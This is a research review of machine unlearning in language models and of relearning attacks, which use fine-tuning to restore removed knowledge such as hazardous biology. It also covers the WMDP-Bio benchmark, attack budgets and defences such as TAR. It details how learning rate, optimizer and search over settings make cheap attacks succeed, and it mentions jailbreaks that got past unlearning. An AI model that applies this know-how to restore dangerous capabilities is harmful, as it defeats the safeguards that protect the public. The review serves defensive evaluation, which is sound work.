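# How durable is machine unlearning against large fine-tuning budgets and reinforcement learning?

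## What do unlearning and relearning mean?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained AI model stop showing certain knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and they pick up things their developers don't want them to know, such as people's addresses, long passages of copyrighted novels, and facts that would help someone build a weapon. The surest remedy is to delete that text and train a new model from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, accept that retraining is the best approach in principle but note that it is often too expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, usually a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on the finished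 model.

People other than the developer can also fine-tune an unlearned model. A relearning attack is further training that aims to restore what the developer removed, and small attacks of this kind have undone most published unlearning methods.

### The forget set, the retain set and the main methods

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the developer wants removed, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should still know. To remove hazardous biology knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used research papers on the subject as the forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set.

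Machine unlearning began with privacy. European and Californian law gives people a right to have their data deleted, so *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) targeted particular sequences of tokens. In that setting, the forget and retain sets divide up the original training data, and the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Unlearning for safety aims to remove a whole ability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that the forget and retain sets are then samples of what to remove and what to keep, and need not come from the training data. The method has to generalise from these samples to everything like them.

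This difference changes what an attack can achieve. Someone who already holds a private record gains nothing by training it back into a model, so the threat to privacy comes from an attacker who has some of the records and wants the others. Much hazardous biology, however, has been published, and an attacker with enough of the papers can teach it to any capable model. Safety unlearning can at most make that teaching require more resources.

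Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the general objective like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is high while the model still shows the unwanted material, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is high when the model does badly on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model forgets much more than intended, and if it is too large, the model hardly forgets at all. Methods differ mainly in their choice of forget loss.

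*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set instead of lowering it. The error can rise without limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other capabilities.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, weakens the push as it succeeds. For each forget example it compares the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the current model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that the original model gave, and it minimises

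$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

When the ratio is close to zero, the loss is also close to zero, and the example has almost no further effect on the weights. As the constant $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, at chosen layers. It pushes them towards a random direction on forget examples and keeps them near their original values on retain examples. Li and colleagues described an early version called CUT.

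Unlearning differs from refusal training, which changes when a model answers but leaves the ability itself intact. A jailbreak, a prompt built to get around the refusal, can therefore still draw out the answer. Unlearning is supposed to remove the ability. Li and colleagues tested this by running an automated search for jailbreaks on the model Yi-34B. The search got past the original model's refusals within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, the test used only one prompt from each of two subjects, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites later work in which hand-written prompts got past RMU.

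### How a relearning attack works

Suppose a model knows 200 facts about an imaginary town called Quillmere, such as who built the bridge, what year the mill burned down, and the name of the baker's dog. Nobody could guess any one fact from the others.

1. The developer puts all 200 in a forget set and runs an unlearning method. The model used to answer 190 of the questions correctly. Now it answers 10.
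2. An attacker gets hold of the unlearned model, along with 40 of the 200 questions and their answers.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those 40 for a few passes. This is plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers.
4. The attacker asks the other 160 questions, and the model answers 130 of them correctly.

In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ that minimises $\ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f')$, where $D_f'$ is the attacker's share of the forget set. The model cannot have learned the 130 answers from the 40 training pairs, so they must already have been in the weights. A good score on the 40 pairs alone would mean very little, because almost any model can memorise 40 answers.

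Deeb and Roger ran essentially this experiment with real facts, training on four fifths of them and testing on the rest. For knowledge from the model's original training, the attack recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy for every method they tested that had spared the model's other knowledge. The attacker's training text can also be much less directly related to what was unlearned. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model produced the name again. The attack also needs little data. Fan and colleagues reversed NPO on hazardous biology with a single pass over as few as 20 to 60 forget examples, and *Beyond Forgetting*, a 2026 study of representation misdirection, reports full recovery after fine-tuning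 on a small number of samples.

Hu and colleagues describe two kinds of people who can do this. The first has the model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and train further, and its developer can't monitor or recall the copies. The second is a customer of a fine-tuning service, who submits training data but has no direct access to the weights. A service is also useful when the weights are public but the model is too large for most people to train on their own hardware, as with the 501.3-billion-parameter open-weight model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

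Both routes can lead to the same model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines put the full weights of its model Inkling online and also offered fine-tuning of it on its own service, Tinker. Tinker's customers can also run reinforcement learning (InfoQ, 2025), which trains the model on its own attempts and rewards the good ones. However, a user's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email in which OpenAI says it is winding down its fine-tuning platform and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027.

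Li and colleagues proposed that a company running a fine-tuning service could apply unlearning again after a customer's training and before anyone uses the resulting model. A developer that releases open weights cannot do this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent relearning in that case.

### Suppression, removal and the clean model

The Quillmere attack worked because the unlearning had only suppressed the facts: they were hidden, but still in the weights. Removal would mean that the model had to learn them again from scratch. Deeb and Roger give removal an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and call the answer $Y$. Training produces weights $\theta$, and unlearning turns them into $U(\theta)$. The unlearning has removed the fact only if

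$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. Put less formally, had history gone the other way, the final weights would look no different apart from the usual randomness of training.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers look for signs of it. The model's answers are a poor sign, as Lee and colleagues showed with two small models, one trained on English and Korean text and the other on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so it would have passed any behavioural test of unlearning. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it far faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly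 as the English-only one, so the faster relearning came from the bilingual model's old weights. They got the same result when the ability to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

Inspecting a model's activations also does not settle whether unlearning has removed knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of their unlearned models. The probes did barely better than chance, which they took as evidence that the knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger object that such probes are too weak to detect what the weights contain. Their own results on RMU support this objection, since fine-tuning recovered the answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that this happens because unlearning mostly alters the few directions that account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and a relearning attack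 restores those directions most easily.

The English-only model in the Korean experiment is an example of a *clean model*: a comparable model trained without the forget data. Papers also call it an oracle or a retrained model. It is the standard for removal because it never had the knowledge in the first place, and yet it is not immune to attack. Give it enough Korean and it will learn Korean. When the attacker's data contain the material itself, then, the fact that an unlearned model ends up knowing it proves nothing. What matters is whether it gets there sooner than the clean model would. One can express this as a relative relearning cost,

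$$R(s) = \frac{C_{\text{unlearned}}(s)}{C_{\text{clean}}(s)},$$

the cost of reaching a score $s$ from the unlearned model divided by the cost of reaching it from the clean one. If the unlearned model needs 50 training steps and the clean model 1,000, the ratio is 0.05 and most of the knowledge was probably still there. A ratio near 1 is what removal should look like.

A high ratio does not prove that the knowledge has been removed, however. Deeb and Roger warn that some methods try to make fine-tuning itself slow or unstable. These methods could raise the ratio without removing the knowledge. A badly damaged model can also look resistant. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a modest relearning attack to unlearned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some of the others regained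 little, but only because unlearning had already wrecked their general behaviour.

The other problem is getting a clean model, since the cost of training one is the reason for unlearning. Many experiments therefore use small models or invented data. On a larger scale, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. The filter was automatic and deliberately broad, so the filtered models only approximate a clean model, but they are still among the best comparisons available.

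### What WMDP-Bio measures

Most of the safety experiments score models on hazardous knowledge, usually with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published. This public multiple-choice test has four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. The current version has 1,273 questions, and the open-weight models that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares score between 78% and 86%. Unlearning succeeds if it lowers the score towards 25% without harming the model's other results. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

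The WMDP-Bio questions deliberately leave out the dangerous material and cover knowledge that is closely related to it or leads up to it. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The benchmark does not test whether a model can plan a project, use tools or guide someone through laboratory work.

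The test also partly measures skill at multiple-choice exams. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that climbs from 25% to 46% under attack may have recovered some biology or only exam skill. To address this, they also used a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that other models could answer from the options alone, and a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. A small gain on the unmodified test may not show that a model has relearned the biology.

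### From small attacks to large ones

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this burdensome. In tests by outside researchers, the best existing defences have lasted several hundred training steps. More steps do not always make an attack more successful. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate fell once relearning went past 40 steps. An attacker's budget also includes the amount and variety of data, the computing power, and the number of different settings the attacker can try. Does unlearning hold as these budgets grow, and does an unlearned model ever come close to the durability of one that never learned the material?

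## How large have attack budgets been, and can they be compared?

Most published relearning attacks have been very short. Their length is measured in training steps, each of which is one update of the weights, computed from a small group of examples called a batch. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed earlier attempts to fine-tune hazardous biology knowledge back into open-weight models, which ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attack for 10,000 steps.

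Their survey leaves out models with fewer than a billion parameters and attacks on anything other than biology. This is presumably why it lists only eight steps for Hu and colleagues, although another of their experiments ran for more than 40. Besides Hu, Fan, and Deeb and Roger, the survey covers work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), Łucki and colleagues (2024), Che and colleagues (2025), Qian and colleagues (2025) and Muhamed and colleagues (2025). The other two studies are by Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), who built a defence called TAR by training a model against simulated attacks, and Qi and colleagues (2025), who retested TAR under different conditions.

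Budgets have mostly stayed small since then. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used 64 steps to restore facts about invented people. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) attacked with either 10 forget examples or 1,000 retain examples. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared about ten defences on hazardous biology with runs of up to 510 steps, stopping each run early if the score passed 60%. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these attacks, at 3,375 steps, in *A Few Steps Further*. They mostly attacked refusal training, along with one unlearning method adapted to the same purpose.

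The first eleven rows below come from O'Brien's survey, and the last three are later studies. The final column shows the number of examples the model processed, counting repeats (batch size times steps).

| Study | Target | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Biology | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | Biology | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
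| Che and colleagues | Biology | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Biology | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Biology | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Biology | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | Biology | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | Biology | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | Biology | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
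| Łucki and colleagues | Biology | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | Biology, computer security | 50 | 4 | about 63 | 250 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | Invented biographies | 40 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Harmful requests | 9,000 | 8 | 3,375 | 27,000 |

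O'Brien and colleagues took the maximum of each column separately, so a study's largest batch and its longest run may come from different experiments, and the last column is an upper limit for their rows. They also recorded how long each attack ran rather than how soon it succeeded, and some of Qi's runs continued well after the attack had succeeded. At least one large attack is missing from the table because Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported extensive fine-tuning of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss but gave no figures for examples, batch size or steps.

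### Why step counts mislead

Łucki's attack ran for six times as many steps as Tamirisa's, but it used one example per step, while Tamirisa's used up to 128. Tamirisa's attack may therefore have processed 21 times as many examples. O'Brien's attack ran for 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa's but processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

Casper and colleagues contrast the several hundred *steps* that the best defences survive in outside tests with the thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* that defenders often report. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the defenders' claims look much stronger than they were. Both of the original figures could describe the same attack, since the 500 steps in Tamirisa's row covered tens of thousands of examples. Outside testers have overturned some defenders' conclusions,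 but part of this gap may just be a difference in units.

Examples also vary in length. O'Brien's attack used passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so a step with 16 of them covered up to 32,768 tokens. A step with four question-and-answer pairs of 50 tokens each would cover only 200. On the same model, the longer step would take up to about 160 times as much compute.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also affects the strength of an attack. In Rosati's experiments, one model unlearned with RMU passed the 60% target in about 23 steps at the highest rate and still hadn't reached it after 510 at the lowest. The optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to the weights, can matter even more. An attack of a thousand steps with an unsuitable optimizer can be weaker than one of 20 steps with a suitable one. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same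 attack with five optimizer settings, and three of them failed as attacks. With stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, no model recovered anything. Another, Adafactor, ruined every model's general abilities.

An attacker can also choose how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

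$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank $r$ of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory, but it also restricts which changes the attack can make. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) found full fine-tuning to be the strongest attack in its tests. Its theory doesn't predict this: the paper bounds recovery by the number and size of the steps, and treats the question of which attack takes larger steps as an empirical one. The Zloczower and TRIAGE attacks both used LoRA, so their step counts may overstate how hard they pushed compared with a full fine-tuning run of the same length.

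Finally, attackers can try more than once. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering and ran a search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the trial that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on a general exam by more than a tenth. They were testing whether models still refuse harmful requests, not whether unlearning holds, but the accounting is the same. Someone who tries 40 settings for 500 steps each has paid for 20,000 steps, though a table of longest runs would list 500. (The real cost would be lower if the attacker abandoned bad settings early, and once someone publishes a setting that works, everyone else pays for one run.)

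O'Brien and colleagues used the largest budget in steps, but did very little of this kind of search. For each model they ran two full fine-tuning attacks and two LoRA attacks at a single learning rate, and reported the average of the four, whereas an attacker would keep the best one.

### The largest attack in compute and money

Total computation is a better common unit, since it takes in batch size, text length and model size together. A standard estimate for training is

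$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to compute how each weight should change. LoRA needs somewhat fewer operations because it keeps most of the weights fixed.

O'Brien's models have 6.9 billion parameters, and the attack trained them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which makes

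$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

Pretraining used 550 billion tokens, or about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the same rule. The largest attack in the table therefore used about 0.06% as many operations as pretraining.

Comparing the number of steps is even odder, because each pretraining step covered 4.2 million tokens, 128 times the maximum for an attack step. All 10,000 attack steps contained about as much text as 73 of the roughly 131,000 pretraining steps.

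The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Pretraining the model took about 15,600 GPU-hours on the slightly older H100. Measured in GPU-hours, the attack used 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, rather than 0.06%, because it ran its hardware much less efficiently. Each GPU performed about 100 trillion operations per second during the attack, compared with 558 trillion during pretraining. At the pretraining rate, the attack would have taken a little over three hours.

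At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour (prices vary), the attack cost about $100. Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their cost estimate is consistent with O'Brien's setup, where 3,000 steps would cost about $30. But those steps would take five hours on the same two GPUs, so finishing in minutes would require smaller batches, shorter texts, a smaller model or more hardware.

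So an ordinary hobbyist could have run the attack that stands out in the table for its size. O'Brien's filtered models were substantially resistant to it, but the attack was still small compared with the resources used to build the model.

### Cost relative to a clean model

Even a budget in dollars doesn't say whether unlearning removed anything, because $100 might be enough to teach the same material to any model. The relative relearning cost corrects for this, but only if the unlearned model and the clean one each face the attack that suits them best. Each cost in the ratio should therefore be the lowest the attacker can find:

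$$R(s) = \frac{\min_h C_{\text{unlearned}}(s, h)}{\min_h C_{\text{clean}}(s, h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the attack's settings, such as its learning rate and batch size, and $C(s,h)$ is the attack budget needed to reach score $s$ with those settings while keeping the model generally useful. Without the minimum over $h$, a defence could get a high ratio just because the tester's learning rate worked poorly against it.

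The ratio of the unlearned model's attack budget to the clean model's is the same in steps, tokens or operations when both face an identical attack, but it can change with the unit when their best settings differ. For example, if the unlearned model needs 500 steps with a batch size of 16 and the clean model needs 4,000 steps with a batch size of 4, the ratio is 0.125 in steps and 0.5 in examples processed. Computation is the safer measure in such cases, and it should include the search for good settings.

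*Distance Is Not Enough* shows why the attack must also be run on the clean model. Under stochastic gradient descent, the paper's unlearned models recovered nothing, but the clean model learned nothing either, so the attack was too weak to show whether the unlearning was durable. The ratio $R(s)$ is informative only if at least one of the two models reaches the score. For example, if the unlearned model reaches it in 50 steps and the clean model still hasn't after 10,000, then $R(s)$ is below 0.005. If neither model reaches it, the experiment can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

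Zloczower and colleagues instead compared the defended model with an undefended one under the same attack. This measures how much a defence delays the attack, not how close the defended model has come to a clean one. They acknowledge that their curves can't show the exact minimum amount of training an attack needs. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps of each run, and an attacker planning a short run would raise it sooner.

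### One cheap attack for every method

Many evaluations fix the attack budget and measure how much unlearned knowledge the attack recovers, rather than measuring the budget needed to reach a fixed score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* defends this approach most clearly. Its attack uses the same budget for every unlearned model: five passes over 50 forget documents in batches of four, or about 63 steps if each document counts as one example.

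TRIAGE uses the same small relearning budget for every model, on the reasoning that if a model regains its old answers after a few dozen steps on a little data, the answers must have been easy to reach. After a very long attack, one could no longer tell recovery from ordinary teaching. Using the same budget also makes the results comparable across unlearning methods. TRIAGE therefore claims only to rank methods at this budget, with a learning rate at the low end of the usual range, and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

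A 63-step attack is a reasonable way to show that unlearning has failed, but a poor way to show that it has worked, because real attackers can keep going. Casper and colleagues' estimate suggests that even someone with very little money could run fifty times as many steps. There is also little reason to expect methods to rank the same under longer attacks. A method that only slows down the early part of an attack would rank well at 63 steps but might rank last at 3,000. A long attack could teach the model the removed knowledge rather than recover it, but running the same attack on a clean model would control for this.

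The time needed to run attacks doesn't fully explain the choice either. TRIAGE's unlearning runs used up to 500 batches of four and took 10 to 15 minutes each, so an attack of similar length should take about as long. Its analysis of each finished model took two to three hours. But computing time adds up when researchers test many combinations. Zloczower and colleagues ran 84 attacks of 3,375 steps each, more than 280,000 steps in all, while an attacker with one target needs only one success.

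Scoring can also weight a result towards small budgets. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measured recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then averaged over the seven gaps between measurements. Each gap counts equally, so the first step has as much weight as the last 32. This average suits a study of how quickly knowledge starts to return, but it gives little information about how much knowledge the attack would eventually recover.

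### What an unlimited budget could mean

The attacker's budget has no natural limit. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the defender has to finish before release, and the attacker can then examine the result and decide how long to train. They cite advice from older research on attacks that fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. It says researchers should check that doubling the number of iterations doesn't make an attack more successful, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

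"Unlimited" could mean training until the score stops rising. Any researcher can test this without estimating the attacker's wealth. But a score can level off because the attacker has used up the data or picked a bad learning rate, and different choices might raise it again. The score can also fall partway through training. A flat curve is therefore good evidence about one attack with one dataset, but weaker evidence about how the model would hold up against other attacks.

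It could also mean *spending a fixed share of the original training compute*, such as 1%. For O'Brien's models that would be 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times the largest attack in the table, and would cost about $1,800 at the same efficiency and the assumed price. Attacks may have stayed smaller partly because of limited data, since 5.5 billion tokens would mean 36 passes over the biology papers O'Brien used, and an attacker would do better to find more text. The same share would cost much more for a larger model, so a result at 1% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model doesn't show what any particular person can afford.

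An attacker with an unlimited budget could train a new model from scratch on data that includes the hazardous material. No defence built into the released weights can prevent this, because the attacker doesn't use them. Rosati and colleagues exclude such attackers from the threat they consider, along with those who can distil the model (train another model to imitate it). This exclusion is harder to justify for small models. At $3 per GPU-hour, fully pretraining one of O'Brien's models would cost about $47,000, which is a small sum for an organisation, though not for a hobbyist.

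The option of training from scratch also limits how much protection unlearning can provide. Once relearning takes more resources than building an equivalent model, making relearning even harder doesn't help the defender. In practice the limit may be far lower, because an attacker who can download a comparable model that still has the knowledge has no reason to attack the unlearned one.

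## Do unlearned models survive longer and better-tuned fine-tuning?

Mostly they don't. A well-chosen learning rate has been enough to undo most of the methods that developers apply after pretraining, often within 100 steps, and longer training has undone the more resistant ones.

### The same attack at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues made the clearest comparison. They tested unlearned versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models that other research groups had published, which avoided the risk of testing a poor reimplementation of a method. They fine-tuned every weight of each model at five learning rates, with three runs per rate, and counted the steps until the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio.

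Rosati and colleagues trained the attacker's model on the benchmark itself, splitting WMDP-Bio into 1,020 questions for training and 255 for testing. A full run took 510 steps of six questions each, which covered the training questions three times. Runs stopped early if the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. The researchers counted this as a success for the defence, since an attacker wants a working model.

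The table below covers five methods besides RMU, NPO and gradient difference. ELM trains a model to be less likely to write text on the unwanted subject. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful material towards random noise, and representation rerouting pushes them at right angles to their original direction. NPO-SAM and TAR are meant to prepare the model for later changes to its weights.

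| Model | Starting score | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300* | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | failed (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | failed (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | failed (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
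| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | failed (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | failed (44%) | 223* | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | failed (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Llama without unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The numbers under each learning rate are average steps to pass 60%. "Failed" means the attack had not reached 60% after 510 steps, and the score it reached is in brackets. An asterisk marks an average that probably includes one failed run.

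TAR shows the effect of the learning rate most clearly. At the lowest rate, it scored 31% after all 510 steps, barely above its starting score. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after about 66 steps, when the attacker had used roughly 400 questions, less than half of the training set.

It is tempting to read the first result as survival of a long attack. But the 510-step attack was probably the weaker of the two. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which (leaving out a small shrinking term) changes the weights by

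$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The fraction is usually no larger than about 1, so the sum of the learning rates roughly limits how far any weight can move. In these runs the rate rose over the first 51 steps and then fell steadily. At a peak of $10^{-6}$ (the slow attack), the rates over 510 steps add up to about $2.6\times10^{-4}$. At a peak of $10^{-5}$ (the fast attack), they reach about $4.0\times10^{-4}$ after only 66 steps. By this rough measure, the slow attack would have needed a run of about 800 steps to let the weights move as far as the fast attack did in 66.

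At the learning rate that worked best against each model, the attack took 10 steps on Llama without unlearning, 20 on ELM, 23 on RMU, 40 on NPO and 66 on TAR. TAR therefore delayed the attacker by 56 steps of six questions each, compared with no unlearning. Only a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data lasted longer.

Some of the attack's effect probably came from practice at taking the test. Rosati and colleagues measured 51% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their test questions, while the paper that introduced TAR reports 70.5% for the same model on the biology questions. The two groups must have scored it differently, and Rosati's method may have missed some of what the model knew. The model without unlearning passed 60% after seeing 60 questions, which is too few to teach much biology but may be enough to teach the answer format. The unlearned models had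 to learn the format too, so the step counts overstate how much training they needed to recover the biology.

How long unlearning lasted also depended partly on chance. At $5\times10^{-6}$, gradient difference lasted 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. Two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit would produce those figures. An attacker who tried only a run like the last one would have thought the defence was strong.

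The same pattern appears in a longer test, which used harmful requests instead of biology questions. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests after 2,597 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it passed 60% in 63 steps, compared with 40 steps for a model with ordinary refusal training.

### TAR and its simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), the best-known attempt to build a model that withstands fine-tuning. The training works roughly as follows.

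1. They unlearned hazardous biology with a method similar to RMU.
2. They simulated an attack by fine-tuning the unlearned model for 64 steps, usually on biology text.
3. At points along the attack, they measured how evenly the attacked model spread its probability across possible next tokens. This quantity is called entropy, and a model with maximum entropy is guessing blindly.
4. They undid the attack, then adjusted the pre-attack weights so that entropy would be higher after a future attack. The same adjustment also preserved the model's performance on the retain set.
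5. They repeated the last three steps 750 times.

In symbols, they looked for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when that model's entropy is high, and the two $\lambda$ constants set the balance. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each starting weight through every step of the attack. That is too expensive for a large model, so they worked out the best change to the attacked weights and applied it directly to the original ones.

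An earlier approach raised the attacker's prediction error instead of the entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell. Maximising entropy kept the error high throughout the simulated attack. As they lengthened the simulation from 8 to 64 steps, the attacker's error stayed high for longer.

They then tested TAR against 26 attacks of 500 steps, most with 64 examples per step. The average score on hazardous biology after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's score on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%.

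An average over 26 attacks can hide a failure, though. If a defence held a model to 30% in 25 attacks and let it reach 70% in the last, the average would be only 31.5%, but an attacker would use the last one. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. Several of the other attacks, including two that used a form of stochastic gradient descent and two with a tenth of the usual learning rate, may have been weak against any model.

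TAR also did best against attacks like those it had trained on. In an earlier version, attacks that mixed training on forget and retain data raised the biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the training, 500-step versions left the score at only 29.7%. The defence generalised from short attacks to longer ones, but the developer had to know about that kind of attack first.

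TAR also probably doesn't remove the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when the biology score stayed low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was poor as well. They argue that preserving general knowledge is the attacker's responsibility. That is reasonable if the goal is to deny attackers a useful model, but the loss of general knowledge suggests that TAR works partly by making the model break under fine-tuning. An attacker who finds gentler settings might avoid the damage.

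### What changed when others tested TAR

The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests against 28 attackers. In December 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested the published TAR model with four of the original attack settings and two new ones. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps. The new settings raised the learning rate over the first 100 steps and then gradually lowered it.

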